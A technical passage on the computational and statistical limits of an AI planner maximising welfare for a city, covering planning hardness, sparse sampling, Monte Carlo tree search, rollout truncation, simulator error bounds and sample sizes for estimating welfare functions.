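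In a later and broader analysis, Stenseke concluded that perfect moral machines are impossible. One reason is that if the effects of actions depend on which other actions accompany them, a machine with n possible actions may have to compare 2^n − 1 combinations. If the order of actions also matters, the number grows even faster. Four actions give 15 combinations and 64 ordered plans. Predicting consequences is also difficult, because calculating or even approximating probabilities in an arbitrary network of causes is NP-hard. Stenseke finds similar obstacles for machines that follow rules or learn virtues instead of judging actions by their consequences.

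The conclusion is sound if "perfect" means finding the exact optimum quickly in every possible world, and if conjectures such as P ≠ NP are true. It is less relevant to a planner for one particular city, because a hardness result describes how the computation needed for the worst cases grows as problems get larger, and the city may be an easy case. Networks in which each cause has few connections often allow fast exact calculation, and a model of a million interchangeable residents needs only a million and one states. Stenseke acknowledges such exceptions, but a builder would have to show that the city is one of them.

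The planner also doesn't need an exact answer. Evaluating a policy exactly can be PP-complete because the answer may depend on a tiny difference. But averaging enough rollouts gives an estimate within 1 of the true value with high probability, however many states there are.

Some hardness results do cover approximations. One of Stenseke's examples is a kindergarten with more children than babysitters, where unattended children keep getting into new mischief. In the general version of this problem, deciding whether the best achievable reward is zero is PSPACE-hard, which rules out fast estimates guaranteed to be within a fixed percentage of the true value. A fast method might still guarantee an estimate within a fixed amount of the true value, which is the kind of error the city planner can tolerate.

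Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *On Controllability of AI* that the worst case matters most in AI safety, as in cryptography, because it shows the minimum resources needed to solve the problem fully. This is a good reason not to certify a planner after testing it on easy cities. But the argument is about what a guarantee must cover, and it gives no evidence that the planner will meet the hard cases in practice.

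### Sampling a tree of futures

Averaging rollouts evaluates a policy that someone has already chosen. To find a good action, the planner also has to consider how it would act later. Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng published a method for this in 2002, called sparse sampling, and Berdoz and Wattenhofer's proposed AI government relies on a version of it. The planner needs a simulator but no list of states, and it works as follows:

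1. From the present state, the planner runs the simulator several times for each possible action and records the next states.
2. It does the same from each of those states, and continues until the tree of possible futures reaches a chosen horizon H.
3. It gives the states at the end of the tree a value of zero or a rough guess.
4. Working backwards, it estimates the value of each action by averaging over the sampled next states, and sets the value of each state to that of its best action.
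5. It takes the best action for the present state, and builds a new tree the following year.

The computation required grows with the horizon but does not depend on the number of states. The accuracy of each average depends on the number of samples, just as an opinion poll's accuracy depends on the number of respondents rather than the size of the country. Every extra year, however, multiplies the size of the tree. With 3 actions and 10 samples for each, the tree ends in 27,000 states after 3 years and about 6 × 10^14 after 10.

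For a tolerance of 1, the city planner has to look 459 years ahead, since all later years together can add at most 1 to the total. The tree would then end in about 10^678 states. Even if every action had only one possible result, there would be 3^459 sequences of actions, or about 10^219. A computer checking 10^18 sequences a second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10^36.

Jonsson, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Planning in Markov Decision Processes with Gap-Dependent Sample Complexity*, give a formula for the case where each action leads to at most B possible next states. With K actions, utilities between 0 and 1, and a tolerance of ε, sparse sampling needs on the order of

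H⁵ (BK)^H / ε²

calls to the simulator. A tighter tolerance is therefore very expensive. Halving it makes the city planner look about 69 years further ahead, and with 3 actions and 2 possible results for each, those years multiply the cost by 6^69, or more than 10^53.

### Savings and lower bounds

Sparse sampling wastes much of its computation on clearly bad actions. Jonsson and colleagues' MDP-GapE algorithm keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of each action. Each simulated future begins with either the action that currently looks best or the strongest alternative, whichever has the wider range between its bounds. At every later step, the algorithm chooses the action with the highest upper bound. It stops when the alternative's upper bound is less than ε above the best-looking action's lower bound.

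The number of samples the planner needs depends on the gap between the best action and each of the others. If putting money into savings is 5 points worse than building clinics, the planner can rule it out with far fewer samples than it would need for an option that is only 1 point worse. The proven bound on the samples needed to rule out an action is inversely proportional to the square of its gap, so the bound for savings is a 25th as large. But the bound also contains the factor (BK)^(H−1), so it still grows exponentially with the horizon.

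Jonsson and colleagues tested the algorithm on 200 random problems with 5 actions, 2 possible next states for each action, and a discount factor of 0.7. For a horizon of 6 steps, it needed a median of 6,300 simulator calls, compared with 8 billion for sparse sampling. For 10 steps and a tighter tolerance, it needed a median of 340,000 calls, compared with 3 × 10^16 for sparse sampling. The median grew by a factor of about 2.7 for each extra step. If that rate continued, a horizon of 459 steps would take around 10^200 calls.

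If the planner can learn only by running the simulator, no search method can avoid exponential computing time in every world. Suppose exactly one 200-year sequence of budgets leads to a utility of 1 for every resident forever after, and every other sequence leads to 0, with no earlier sign of which is right. The right sequence is worth about 13 points more than any other, but the planner can find it only by trying sequences one by one, and there are about 10^95 of them.

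Even substantial knowledge about the optimal values does not remove this difficulty in the worst case. In *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) studied a planner that receives d numbers, called features, for every pair of state and action. The optimal value of each pair is guaranteed to be exactly a weighted sum of its features, with the same weights everywhere, so only the d weights are unknown. They proved that the number of simulator calls needed in the worst case still grows exponentially in either d or the horizon, whichever gives the smaller number. With discounting, it grows exponentially in d.

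The proof uses the fact that high-dimensional space has room for exponentially many directions that are all nearly perpendicular to one another. Weisz and colleagues give each action one of these directions as its features and point the hidden weights in the direction of one action. That action is better than the rest, which all look almost the same, so a wrong guess reveals hardly anything about the right one. The simulator's random rewards appear at the final step, but the right action's advantage there is exponentially small, so sampling doesn't reveal it either.

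The construction needs an enormous number of actions, so its result does not cover a planner with only three. Weisz and colleagues also describe earlier proofs that a polynomial number of calls is enough under a stronger assumption, that the features can express the values of all policies, not just the optimal values.

### Sharing futures between actions

A tree grows exponentially because each branch gets its own sampled futures. *Graph Sparse Sampling* (Lev-Yehudi and Indelman, 2026) proposes a planner whose branches share them. For each future year, the planner draws one set of C possible states and uses it to evaluate every action from every state in the previous year's set. It weights each sampled state by the probability that the action leads there, divided by the probability with which the planner drew that state. The weighted average of the sampled states' values estimates the value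 of the action. The number of states stays at C in every future year instead of multiplying from year to year.

The proof of polynomial cost requires that the weights never exceed some number D, for any state, action or year. This is called an overlap condition, because it holds when the shared set covers the likely results of every action reasonably well. The proof also assumes that the planner considers every action, knows the exact transition probabilities, and has exact values for the last year. With a horizon of T years and rewards no larger than R, a near-optimal choice then takes on the order of

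R² D² T⁵ / ε²

simulator calls, leaving out logarithmic factors. The number of arithmetic operations is larger, because the planner compares every state in one year with every state in the next. It grows with D⁴ and T⁹.

For the city planner, T⁵ is about 2 × 10^13, and the corresponding number of operations is about 3 × 10^24 if D is 1. A machine doing 10^18 operations a second would take about a month. But D can only be 1 if every action in every state has the same consequences, so no planning would be needed. At D = 10, the bound on operations is 10,000 times higher.

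Lev-Yehudi and Indelman tested the method on three simulated control tasks, including landing a spacecraft and moving a robot arm. In a task where an outside rotation increasingly disturbed the motion, the method matched or beat two tree-based planners at every time budget tested. In the landing task, the tree-based planners did best at the shortest budgets. The states in these tasks had at most ten dimensions, and the planners started from reasonable hand-written controllers.

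A city has a dimension for every resident, and the overlap condition can fail badly. Suppose each resident has a 60% chance of staying in the same condition next year, well or ill, independently of the others. D is then at least 1.2 raised to the number of residents, however the planner draws its shared set. For 100 residents, this minimum is about 80 million, which multiplies the bound on the operations by about 5 × 10^31. For a million residents, D has more than 79,000 digits.

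If the residents are interchangeable, the planner can draw the number of healthy residents uniformly at random from 0 to a million, which keeps D at about 800. But the city then has only a million and one states, so the planner could solve the recursion for all of them directly.

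## Shortening the horizon and simulating the future

A planner can evaluate one fixed policy by averaging over many rollouts, without building an enormous tree of futures. No rollout can run forever, so the planner needs a rule for ending each one.

### Cutting the sum off

The simplest rule sets a truncation horizon H. The planner adds up the discounted welfare of years 0 to H − 1 and ignores all later years. A year's welfare is at most 1, so the ignored years are worth at most

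γ^H + γ^(H+1) + γ^(H+2) + … = γ^H/(1 − γ)

The largest possible total is 1/(1 − γ), so truncation loses at most a fraction γ^H of the range. For the city planner, keeping the error to 1% requires 0.99^H ≤ 0.01, or a horizon of at least 459 years. The same error limit requires 44 years at a discount factor of 0.9 and 4,603 years at 0.999.

Utility is never negative here, so truncation can only make the total too low, by at most 1 at 459 years. Adding half of the largest possible shortfall to every estimate would centre the error range on zero. A horizon of 390 years, where the shortfall is at most about 2, would then keep the error within 1. But adding the same constant to every option does not change their ranking, so this correction would not fix a biased ranking, which is the main danger of truncation.

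Truncation favours options whose benefits come early and whose harms come late. Suppose the city can either neglect its water pipes or maintain them. Neglect keeps average utility at 0.8 for 50 years and at 0.3 after that, while maintenance keeps it at 0.6 forever. Over the unlimited horizon, maintenance is worth 60 and neglect about 49.7. With a horizon of 50 years, the planner scores maintenance at 23.7 and neglect at 31.6, so it chooses neglect.

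Making a new plan every year does not fix this. If a flood barrier takes 60 years to build, a planner with a 50-year horizon counts only its cost. The following year the benefits are still 60 years away, so the planner never starts building.

Under the stated objective, a 459-year horizon causes little distortion. If average utility fell from 1 to 0 in year 459 and stayed there, the loss would be 0.99 points. A planner with that horizon ignores the collapse and would accept it for any earlier gain, however small. An exact planner would accept it for a gain of 1 point, so nearly all of this indifference comes from the discount factor and is specification error.

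### Stopping at random

The planner can remove the truncation bias by ending each simulation at random. After each simulated year it stops with probability 1 − γ, or 1%, and it adds up welfare without discounting. If N is the last simulated year, year t counts only if the simulation has survived t chances to stop, which has probability γ^t. The expected total is therefore

E [ Σ_{t≤N} r(s_t) ] = Σ_t P(N ≥ t) E [ r(s_t) ] = Σ_t γ^t E [ r(s_t) ]

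which is the stated objective. The first step requires that the decision to stop is independent of events in the simulated city. It also swaps an infinite sum and an expectation, which bounded utility allows, as *Stochastic Policy Gradient Ascent in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2018) shows in detail.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons*, Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte (2025) trace the equivalence to Derman's 1970 work and note that it holds only in expectation.

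The average simulation covers 1/(1 − γ) = 100 years, less than a quarter of the 459 that truncation needs. The program must count the present year before checking whether to stop. Checking first multiplies every value by 0.99, which can cause an error as large as the planner's whole tolerance of 1.

Random stopping avoids bias but adds variance. If every resident always had utility 1, every discounted total would be exactly 100. With random stopping, the total is the number of years simulated, which has a mean of 100 and a variance of γ/(1 − γ)², or 9,900. By comparison, totals confined to the range from 0 to 100 can have a variance of at most 2,500. On average, one simulation in a hundred stops after a single year and returns a total of 1.

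The source of the uncertainty determines which method needs less computation. If welfare is steady, one truncated simulation is enough and random stopping wastes computation. But if half of all futures are permanently good, with utility 1, and half are permanently bad, with utility 0, the variance is about 2,450 for a truncated total and 7,450 for a randomly stopped one. Randomly stopped simulations are shorter, so the planner can run 4.59 times as many of them in the same number of simulated years, and their average has about a third less variance than the average of the truncated ones.

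Fox and Glynn (1989), in *Simulating Discounted Costs*, compared several such methods by their variance for a given computing budget. Truncation did worse than the other methods as the budget grew, but they noted that it may do better when the budget is modest, the discount rate is large and the simulated system rarely or never returns to a state from which it starts afresh. Cui, Fu and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Unbiased Estimation for Expected Cumulative Discounted Cost*, derived the best probability distributions for the stopping time, which may differ from the one above. If the planner stops less often than the discount factor implies, it can keep the estimate unbiased by giving later years a smaller weight.

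A planner that truncates can also mix short and long simulations, because early years carry more weight. *Truncating Trajectories in Monte Carlo Policy Evaluation* (2024) describes a way to set the mix in advance, using only the discount factor, that narrows the guaranteed margin of error. This schedule can make estimates less accurate if the early years are predictable and most of the uncertainty comes later.

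### The cost of judging one policy

Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of rollouts that is enough whatever the distribution of totals looks like. If n independent totals all lie in a range of width R, the probability that their average misses the true mean by ε or more is at most

2 exp(−2nε²/R²)

With R = 100 and ε = 1, this probability falls to 5% at n = 18,445. Each rollout lasts 459 years, so together they cover about 8.5 million simulated years. If updating one resident for one year takes a billionth of a second, simulating a million residents over all the rollouts takes under two and a half hours.

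These figures allow an error of 1 from sampling and another of up to 1 from truncation. To keep their sum within 1, the planner could allow 0.5 for each. It would then need 73,778 rollouts of 528 years, or about 39 million simulated years, which would still take less than half a day to compute.

Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case, in which half the futures total 0 and half total 100, so most policies need far fewer rollouts than it requires. If the totals had a standard deviation of 5, about 100 rollouts would be enough for an error of 1. *Adaptive Agent Design* (2026) uses the same inequality for truncated rollouts and notes that its bound on the variance grows as γ approaches 1. The inequality does not apply in this form to random stopping, because those totals have no upper limit. When utility is always 1, Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, requires 198,000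 randomly stopped rollouts, or about 20 million simulated years.

### Rollouts measure the default policy

A planner that compares actions using rollouts has to assume how later actions will be chosen. It usually assumes a default policy, such as choosing every later action at random. The rollouts then estimate each action's value if the default policy follows, which can differ greatly from its value under the best continuation.

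Suppose option A is worth 60 whatever the city does later. Option B buys land for a bus network, and is worth 80 if the next five budgets all go to buses and 40 otherwise. A default policy that picks among three actions at random funds buses five times in a row in only 1 of 243 rollouts on average, so B's estimated value is about 40.2. The planner therefore picks A, which is worth 20 less than B followed by five bus budgets. More rollouts don't correct the error, because the estimate for B converges to 40.2 instead of 80.

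*Learning to Play Imperfect-Information Games by Imitating an Oracle Planner* (2020) notes that in two-player games, random rollouts value a move as if both players will act randomly from then on, and lists this as a limitation of simple rollout methods. A better default policy helps because, if the values are exact, choosing each year's action by its value under the default policy does at least as well as following that policy throughout.

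### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search reduces the bias by replacing the start of the default policy with choices that improve as the search proceeds. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) describes the usual form, in which each simulation has these steps:

1. Starting from the present state, the planner moves through the states already in its tree. In each one it chooses the action with the highest score, which is the action's average total so far plus a bonus for actions it has tried less often.
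2. When it reaches a state outside the tree, it adds that state and finishes the simulation with the default policy.
3. It adds the resulting total to the record of every state and action it passed through in the tree.

After the last simulation, the planner takes the action it has explored most. This method tries promising actions more often, whereas sparse sampling tries every action equally often.

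*Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (Kocsis and Szepesvári, 2006) introduced the best-known version, UCT. Its bonus is proportional to √(ln N / n), where N counts visits to the state and n counts the times the planner chose the action there. The bonus of a neglected action slowly rises, so the planner eventually tries every action again. In the bus example, B's average starts near 40. As the tree grows to include the following budgets, repeated funding gives better results, so the planner chooses it more often and B's average rises towards 80.

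Kocsis and Szepesvári argued that the bias shrinks in proportion to log(n)/n after n simulations, and that the probability of choosing the wrong action goes to zero. They tested UCT on random game trees with two moves per turn and a depth of 20. Plain rollouts levelled off at a significant failure rate. UCT converged on the right move after examining about as many final positions as alpha-beta search, a standard exact method for games. The number of simulations UCT needed still grew exponentially with depth.

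According to *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019), the original proof requires the search's losses to stay exponentially close to their average, which is unlikely to hold in general. Later proofs use a bonus that grows polynomially instead of logarithmically. An early one covered only deterministic worlds, according to *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026). For worlds with random outcomes, *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Monte-Carlo Tree_Search* (2024) proves that the error at the present state can shrink in proportion to 1/√n.

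A method with good long-run guarantees can still take a very long time to find the best plan. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) gives an example that can be applied to a 20-year building programme. Abandoning the programme at once earns 0.95, abandoning it after one year earns 0.90, and so on down to 0 after 19 years, while completing it earns 1. Because the reward for abandoning the programme falls with each year of building, UCT spends nearly all its simulations on abandoning it early. UCT's bonus should make each action's score an upper limit on what that action could achieve, but here the bonus is too small.

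Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected an oversight in the original proofs and extended them to the search rule of the game-playing system AlphaZero. They assumed the search gives both actions equal prior weight and can revisit branches it has finished. For a depth of 20 and an exploration constant of 4, their formula gives at least 2^256 simulations, or about 10^77, before the search first completes the programme. Their worked example gives 2^2048, which does not follow from the formula. A breadth-first search of the same tree would take about a million steps.

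Such cases do not show that tree search usually fails. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) points out that worst-case results cannot explain why UCT plays Go well with a limited number of simulations. AlphaZero learns its prior weights, and a network that had learned to favour completing the programme would shorten the search. The worrying cases for the city planner are projects that look worse at every stage until they are finished.

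Coquelin and Munos also proposed safer search rules. One enlarges the bonus near the start of the tree, which prevents the very long wait but makes the search try all actions almost equally for a time that grows exponentially with the depth. Another assumes that futures with the same beginning have similar values, so the planner can discard whole branches early. Discounting guarantees some similarity, but at γ = 0.99 two futures that share their first 69 years can still differ by 50 points.

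### When random rollouts are good enough

The bias from a random default policy is harmless if the action that looks best under random continuation is also best under optimal continuation. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, measured how often this happens. They computed exact values for 155 deterministic environments from common benchmarks, including Atari games and small gridworlds, by listing every state of each one. In 104 of them, about two-thirds, always choosing the action with the highest value under random continuation was optimal.

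The same property predicted how well PPO, a standard learning algorithm, would do. PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of the 104 environments with the property and in only 15 of the 51 without it.

When looking one step ahead is not enough, looking a few steps ahead may be. Laidlaw and colleagues analysed an algorithm that tries every sequence of k actions and finishes each with m random rollouts. They defined the *effective horizon* as the smallest value of k + log_A m for which the algorithm finds an optimal policy at least half the time, where A is the number of actions. The effective horizon measures how much search a problem needs, and differs from the truncation horizon H, which is the number of years in the sum. In the bus example, the algorithm would try all 3^6 = 729 sequences of six budgets, one of which reveals B's full value of 80.

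The effective horizon can be short even when the benefits arrive after a long delay. Laidlaw and colleagues describe an environment in which every right action earns a reward, and show that moving all the rewards to the end leaves the effective horizon about as short as before. But if only one exact sequence of actions earns a reward, the effective horizon is as long as the whole episode. Random rollouts could therefore detect the value of a clinic that produces its benefits in 40 years whatever happens in between, but they would miss the value of a bus network that needs five right decisions in a row.

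The results are encouraging but may not carry over to a city. The environments had no randomness after the start, and episodes lasted between 10 and 200 steps. Designers also tend to build games that people can learn, so good early moves in them may be recognizable unusually often.

### Errors in the simulator

Every method so far estimates value in the simulated city. Rawat notes that simulated trajectories take almost no resources to generate, but that the successes of reinforcement learning depend on accurate simulators. If the simulator uses a wrong probability, running more rollouts will not correct it.

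The simulation lemma bounds the damage. It measures simulator error by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and the real city give to any event in the next year. If this difference is at most δ in every state and the yearly welfare is correct, the standard version of the lemma bounds the error in a policy's value by

γδ/(1 − γ)²

With δ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, this is 9.9 points out of 100. A simulator whose probabilities are accurate to within a tenth of a percentage point could therefore produce an error almost ten times the planner's tolerance.

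Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derived the smallest bound that is always valid. In any year, real and simulated events can agree with a probability of at least 1 − δ, so after t years at least a fraction (1 − δ)^t of the two distributions still overlaps. The remaining fraction can change welfare in year t by at most 1. Adding up the discounted differences gives

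1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

which is 9.0 points in the example. The standard version is higher because it adds δ every year without limit, as if more than the whole probability could eventually be wrong. At δ = 0.02 it gives 198 points, which is impossible on a scale of 100, while the tight bound gives about 66.

An error of 9.0 occurs if utility in the simulator is always 1, but the real city has a 0.1% chance each year of falling permanently to 0. The simulator then gives the policy a value of 100, but its true value is about 91. To guarantee an error of at most 1, the builder would need δ to be no more than about 0.0001. Past data can hardly establish this for a rare disaster. Ruling out a yearly chance of collapse of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 years of observation without a collapse.

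The lemma's bound can also be far too loose for a large population. Suppose every resident independently has a 50% chance of being well each year, and the simulator uses 50.1%. Across a million residents, the simulator's expected number who are well is off by 1,000, which is two standard deviations, so the total variation is about 0.68. The tight bound then allows an error of 98.5 points, although the actual error is about 0.1. The planner needs accurate average welfare, which is a much weaker requirement than accurate probabilities for every state of the city.

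The simulator also needs to be accurate only in the situations the policy leads to. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) writes the error in a policy's value as a discounted sum of one-year errors along the futures the policy produces in the real world. It cites Lobel and Parr's result as a reason to improve how simulators learn, since a better analysis of the same simulator can gain little.

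### Compounding error in learned simulators

Nobody can write down the rules of a whole city, so the planner would probably use a *world model*, a simulator that a neural network learns from data. To forecast many steps ahead, the model uses each prediction as the starting point for the next, so an early error can grow. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds this growth. If two slightly different states end up at most L times as far apart after one step, and each prediction adds an error of at most ε, the error after H steps is at most ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1). With ε = 0.001 and L = 1.1, the bound is about 1.2 after 50 steps. With the same ε and L = 0.9, earlier errors shrink at each step and the total never exceeds 0.01.

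*SmallWorlds* (2025) found both patterns when it tested four world models on simple physical tasks. MoSim was accurate at first, but its error then grew exponentially. The error of the other three models grew less, possibly because they gradually lost the details of the starting state and relied on what they had learned about the dynamics in general. In a task with a spinning object, the error fell over time, probably because the object came to rest.

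How quickly prediction errors build up depends considerably on the model's design. *SkyJEPA* (2026) compared drone models' errors when they ran on their own predictions and when they received the true state at every step. The gap was much smaller for a model that predicts a compressed internal description of the state. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses 100 models instead of the usual handful and normalises their internal signals, which limits how far a prediction can drift in one step. The possible drift then grows linearly with the number of steps instead of exponentially. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews several such remedies and concludes that none eliminates the problem.

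A model with visible errors can still be useful for choosing actions. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), a comparison model's predicted images of robot tasks were severely corrupted by step 100. Predictions from a model trained to resist compounding error degraded less, and within the range tested, longer imagined rollouts from it produced better policies. But predicting 100 steps of a robot arm is very different from predicting 459 years of a city, and no comparable test exists for forecasts of welfare over centuries.

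Many practical methods limit compounding error by keeping rollouts short. For the city planner, a shorter horizon alone would increase the worst-case error. With δ = 0.001, cutting the horizon from 459 years to 100 reduces the largest possible simulator error from about 8.6 points to 2.5, but raises the largest possible truncation error from 1 to about 37. A forecast of one year's welfare can be off by at most 1, and ignoring a year in which everyone would have fared well causes an error at least as large. Short rollouts therefore help only if the planner has another way to estimate welfare in the years it no longer simulates.

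## Sampling people instead of counting everyone

So far, the planner has scored each simulated year by adding up the utilities of a million residents. It can instead average the utilities of a random sample of them. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that 18,445 people, the same number as for rollouts, are enough to bring the sample average within 0.01 of the true average with 95% confidence.

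### How many people an average needs

The required panel size depends little on the size of the population. Berdoz and Wattenhofer use a version of the inequality for panels that never include the same person twice. Under this version, a world of 8 billion still needs a panel of 18,445 people, while a city of a million needs about 18,100 and a city of 100,000 about 15,600. As with rollouts, these figures cover the worst case. If utilities had a standard deviation of 0.2, about 1,500 people would be enough.

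Suppose the planner uses the same panel every year. If its members fare 0.01 better than the city average each year, the error in the discounted sum is 0.01 × 100 = 1, which is the whole tolerance. With a fresh panel each year, the errors partly cancel, and the typical error is about 14 times smaller. A fixed panel helps when the planner compares two policies, because any error common to both cancels out. But a fixed panel with too many bus riders will overstate the benefit of buses every year.

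The planner can even draw just one resident at random for each rollout. That resident's discounted total in a random future lies between 0 and 100, and its expected value is the stated objective. With 18,445 such rollouts, the combined sampling error from people and futures stays within 1. Over a 459-year horizon, this takes 8.5 million utility evaluations instead of 8.5 trillion. If illness spreads between residents, the simulator still has to track everyone, so the simulation itself may take as much computing as before.

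If the objective is total utility, an error of 0.01 in the average becomes an error of 10,000 in the yearly total and up to a million in the discounted total. The maximum discounted total is 100 million, so the error is still at most 1%. A fixed absolute tolerance is much harder to meet. To estimate the yearly total to within 100, the planner would need a panel of about 994,600 people, almost the entire city.

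Even 8.5 million evaluations are a lot to collect from real people. Berdoz and Wattenhofer also assume that panel members can judge entire states of society, which they list as a limitation. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) reduces the burden by assuming that each person's utility is a weighted sum of d features of the outcome, with personal weights. Average welfare then depends only on the average weights, which the planner can learn by asking each person one question. This takes on the order of (d/ε²) log(1/δ) people, where δ is the allowed probability of failure, so doubling the number of features doubles the panel. The planner can then score outcomes that no panel member has considered, provided the features capture what people care about.

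### Welfare functions that favour the worst off

Berdoz and Wattenhofer's sampling lemma covers a family of social welfare functions called power means:

W_q = [ (1/N) Σ_i u_i^q ]^(1/q)

With q = 1 this is the average. Lower values of q give more weight to people who fare badly. The limit at q = 0 is the geometric mean, also called Nash welfare, q = −1 gives the harmonic mean, and as q falls without limit the result approaches the minimum. If a panel of n people comes from a population of N, the probability that its power mean is off by ε or more is at most

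2 exp( −2nε²Γ / [(1 − n/N)(1 + 1/m)] )

where m is the smaller of n and N − n. The factor Γ depends on q and on the lowest and highest possible utilities, a and b. For the average, Γ is 1/(b − a)². For other values of q, the proof applies the inequality to the average of u^q and converts the error back. This makes low utilities expensive. The reciprocals of utilities between 0.1 and 1 run from 1 to 10, and if a is 0 they have no upper limit, so the lemma requires a to be positive.

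These are the panel sizes that the lemma gives for a city of a million, an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence:

| Welfare function | Utilities from 0.1 to 1 | Utilities from 0.01 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 14,700 | 17,800 |
| Geometric mean | 90,700 | 285,200 |
| Harmonic mean | 856,700 | 998,600 |
| Minimum | 950,000 | 950,000 |

The lemma overstates the panel size needed for the harmonic mean. With utilities from 0.1 to 1, the harmonic mean is hardest to estimate in a city where about 3.5% of residents have a utility of 0.1 and the rest have 1. By a normal approximation, that city needs a panel of about 34,000, which is still more than twice the panel needed for the average.

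In *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, Cousins (2021) concludes from a two-group example that no fixed sample size is enough to estimate Nash welfare in every case. Everyone in one group has utility 1, while each observation of the other group gives 1 with a small probability p and otherwise 0. With equal weights, the Nash welfare of the two groups' expected utilities is √p. If p is 0.0004, Nash welfare is 0.02, but 1,000 observations of the second group will all be 0 about two-thirds of the time, making the estimate 0. The same sample would put the second group's average off by only 0.0004. Giving the second group less weight makes the problem worse. With a weight of 0.1, Nash welfare is p^0.1, which is still 0.1 when p is one in ten billion.

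For the minimum, the lemma's bound on the probability of a large error is 1 − n/N. If one resident is much worse off than everyone else, a panel of 18,445 has about a 98% chance of missing that person. The panel is far better for estimating a low percentile, because the chance that it misses all of the worst-off 1,000 residents is about one in 100 million. A builder who cares about the worst off could therefore use the average utility of the bottom 1%, about 184 of whom would be on the panel. This would change the stated objective, and one person's suffering would hardly affect the new one.

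### A few people with extreme utilities

An average is also hard to estimate if utilities are unbounded. Suppose one resident has a utility of 1,000,000 and everyone else has 0, so the true average is 1. The panel's average is about 54 if that resident is on it and 0 otherwise.

Sampling error can also shrink slowly under less extreme distributions. If the variance of utilities is finite, sampling 100 times as many people reduces the typical error tenfold. If very large utilities are common enough to make the variance infinite, the same improvement can require 1,000 times as many people, or more.

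Heitzig and Potham's power objective can have this problem at the lower end. If ξ is 1, someone with a 1% chance of achieving their only possible goal has a utility of −10,000. If 100 residents are in that position and everyone else has a utility of −1, those 100 account for half of the city's total. About 16% of the time, a panel of 18,445 will include none of them, and the estimate will be only half the true disempowerment. Capping utilities at −100 would make the estimate stable, but it would cut these residents' share of the total from a half to 1%. If the builder knows where such people are likely to be, a better remedy is to sample them more heavily and reduce each one's weight in proportion.

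The 2026 version of the objective avoids the long tail because Heitzig and Potham require each person's list of goals to include one that the current state already fulfils. Every person's term then lies between −1 and 0, and the usual panel size applies. But an error of 0.01 may still be too large, because a person who can choose among a thousand goals has a term of only −0.001.

### The bias of noisy reciprocals

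The panel sizes above were calculated for a planner that knows each member's utility exactly. If the planner has to estimate utilities, random noise in the estimates biases a nonlinear welfare function. Suppose a person's power, counted in options instead of bits, is truly 1, but the planner's estimate is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance. The estimate is right on average, but its reciprocal is either 2 or 0.667, which averages 1.33 instead of 1.

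An objective that sums such reciprocals, as Heitzig and Potham's does when ξ is 1, would overstate this person's disempowerment by a third. Adding more people doesn't reduce this error, because if every resident's estimate has the same noise, the average reciprocal over a million residents is still about 1.33.

The bias can reverse a choice. If a person has four options and the estimate is equally likely to be 2 or 6, the average reciprocal is 1/3, the same as if the person had exactly three. The planner would then rather give that person 3.1 options it can measure exactly than 4 it measures poorly. It would tend to favour policies that make people's lives easy to predict.

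Noise earlier in the calculation can bias the result in the opposite direction, but the two biases won't necessarily cancel. The power formula squares a person's chance of attaining each goal. With a 10% chance at each of 1,000 goals, the person has 1,000 × 0.1² = 10 effective options. If the planner estimates each chance from ten simulations and sums the squares of those estimates, it gets 19 on average.

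Several corrections are available:

- **Multiply independent estimates.** Multiplying two independent estimates of a chance, instead of squaring one, removes the bias of the square completely.
- **Average before inverting.** For small errors, the bias of a reciprocal is about σ²/μ³, where μ is the true value and σ² is the variance of the estimate. Averaging 25 independent estimates of the person's power reduces the bias in the first example from 0.33 to about 0.01. In their 2025 algorithm, Heitzig and Potham train a network to predict each person's power and take the reciprocal afterwards, which is the right order if the network is accurate.
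- **Subtract the estimated bias.** With two independent estimates, the planner can double the reciprocal of their average and subtract the average of their reciprocals. In the example this gives 2 × 1.167 − 1.333 = 1 on average. This is a simple case of the jackknife, a standard statistical method that usually removes most of the bias but not all of it.
- **Report a range.** Cousins shows that if everyone's utility lies within known margins, inserting all the lower limits and then all the upper limits gives a range that contains true welfare. For a power between 0.5 and 1.5, the reciprocal lies between 0.67 and 2. The range doesn't remove the bias, but it shows how large it could be.

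Heitzig and Potham also suggest adding a small constant to each person's power to prevent division by zero. With a constant of 0.01, someone whose true power is 0.01 contributes 50 instead of 100, so this understates disempowerment most for the people with the least power.

Sampling people can create a similar bias if the parameter η differs from 1, because the formula then raises each period's sum to the power η. Suppose two people's terms are 1 and 1/2. Drawing one person at random and doubling their term gives an estimate of 2 or 1, which averages to the true sum of 1.5. But if η is 1.1, the estimates raised to that power average 1.572, while the true value is 1.562. This bias is negligible for a panel of thousands.

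### People missing from the sample

Random sampling works only if everyone who counts has a known chance of selection and everyone selected answers. Suppose 80% of residents are healthy, with utility 0.8, and 20% are ill, with utility 0.2. The true average is 0.68. If 60% of healthy residents and 20% of ill residents answer the survey, the average among respondents is about 0.75. An error of that size in every year adds about 7 points to the discounted total, and inviting more people doesn't reduce the error.

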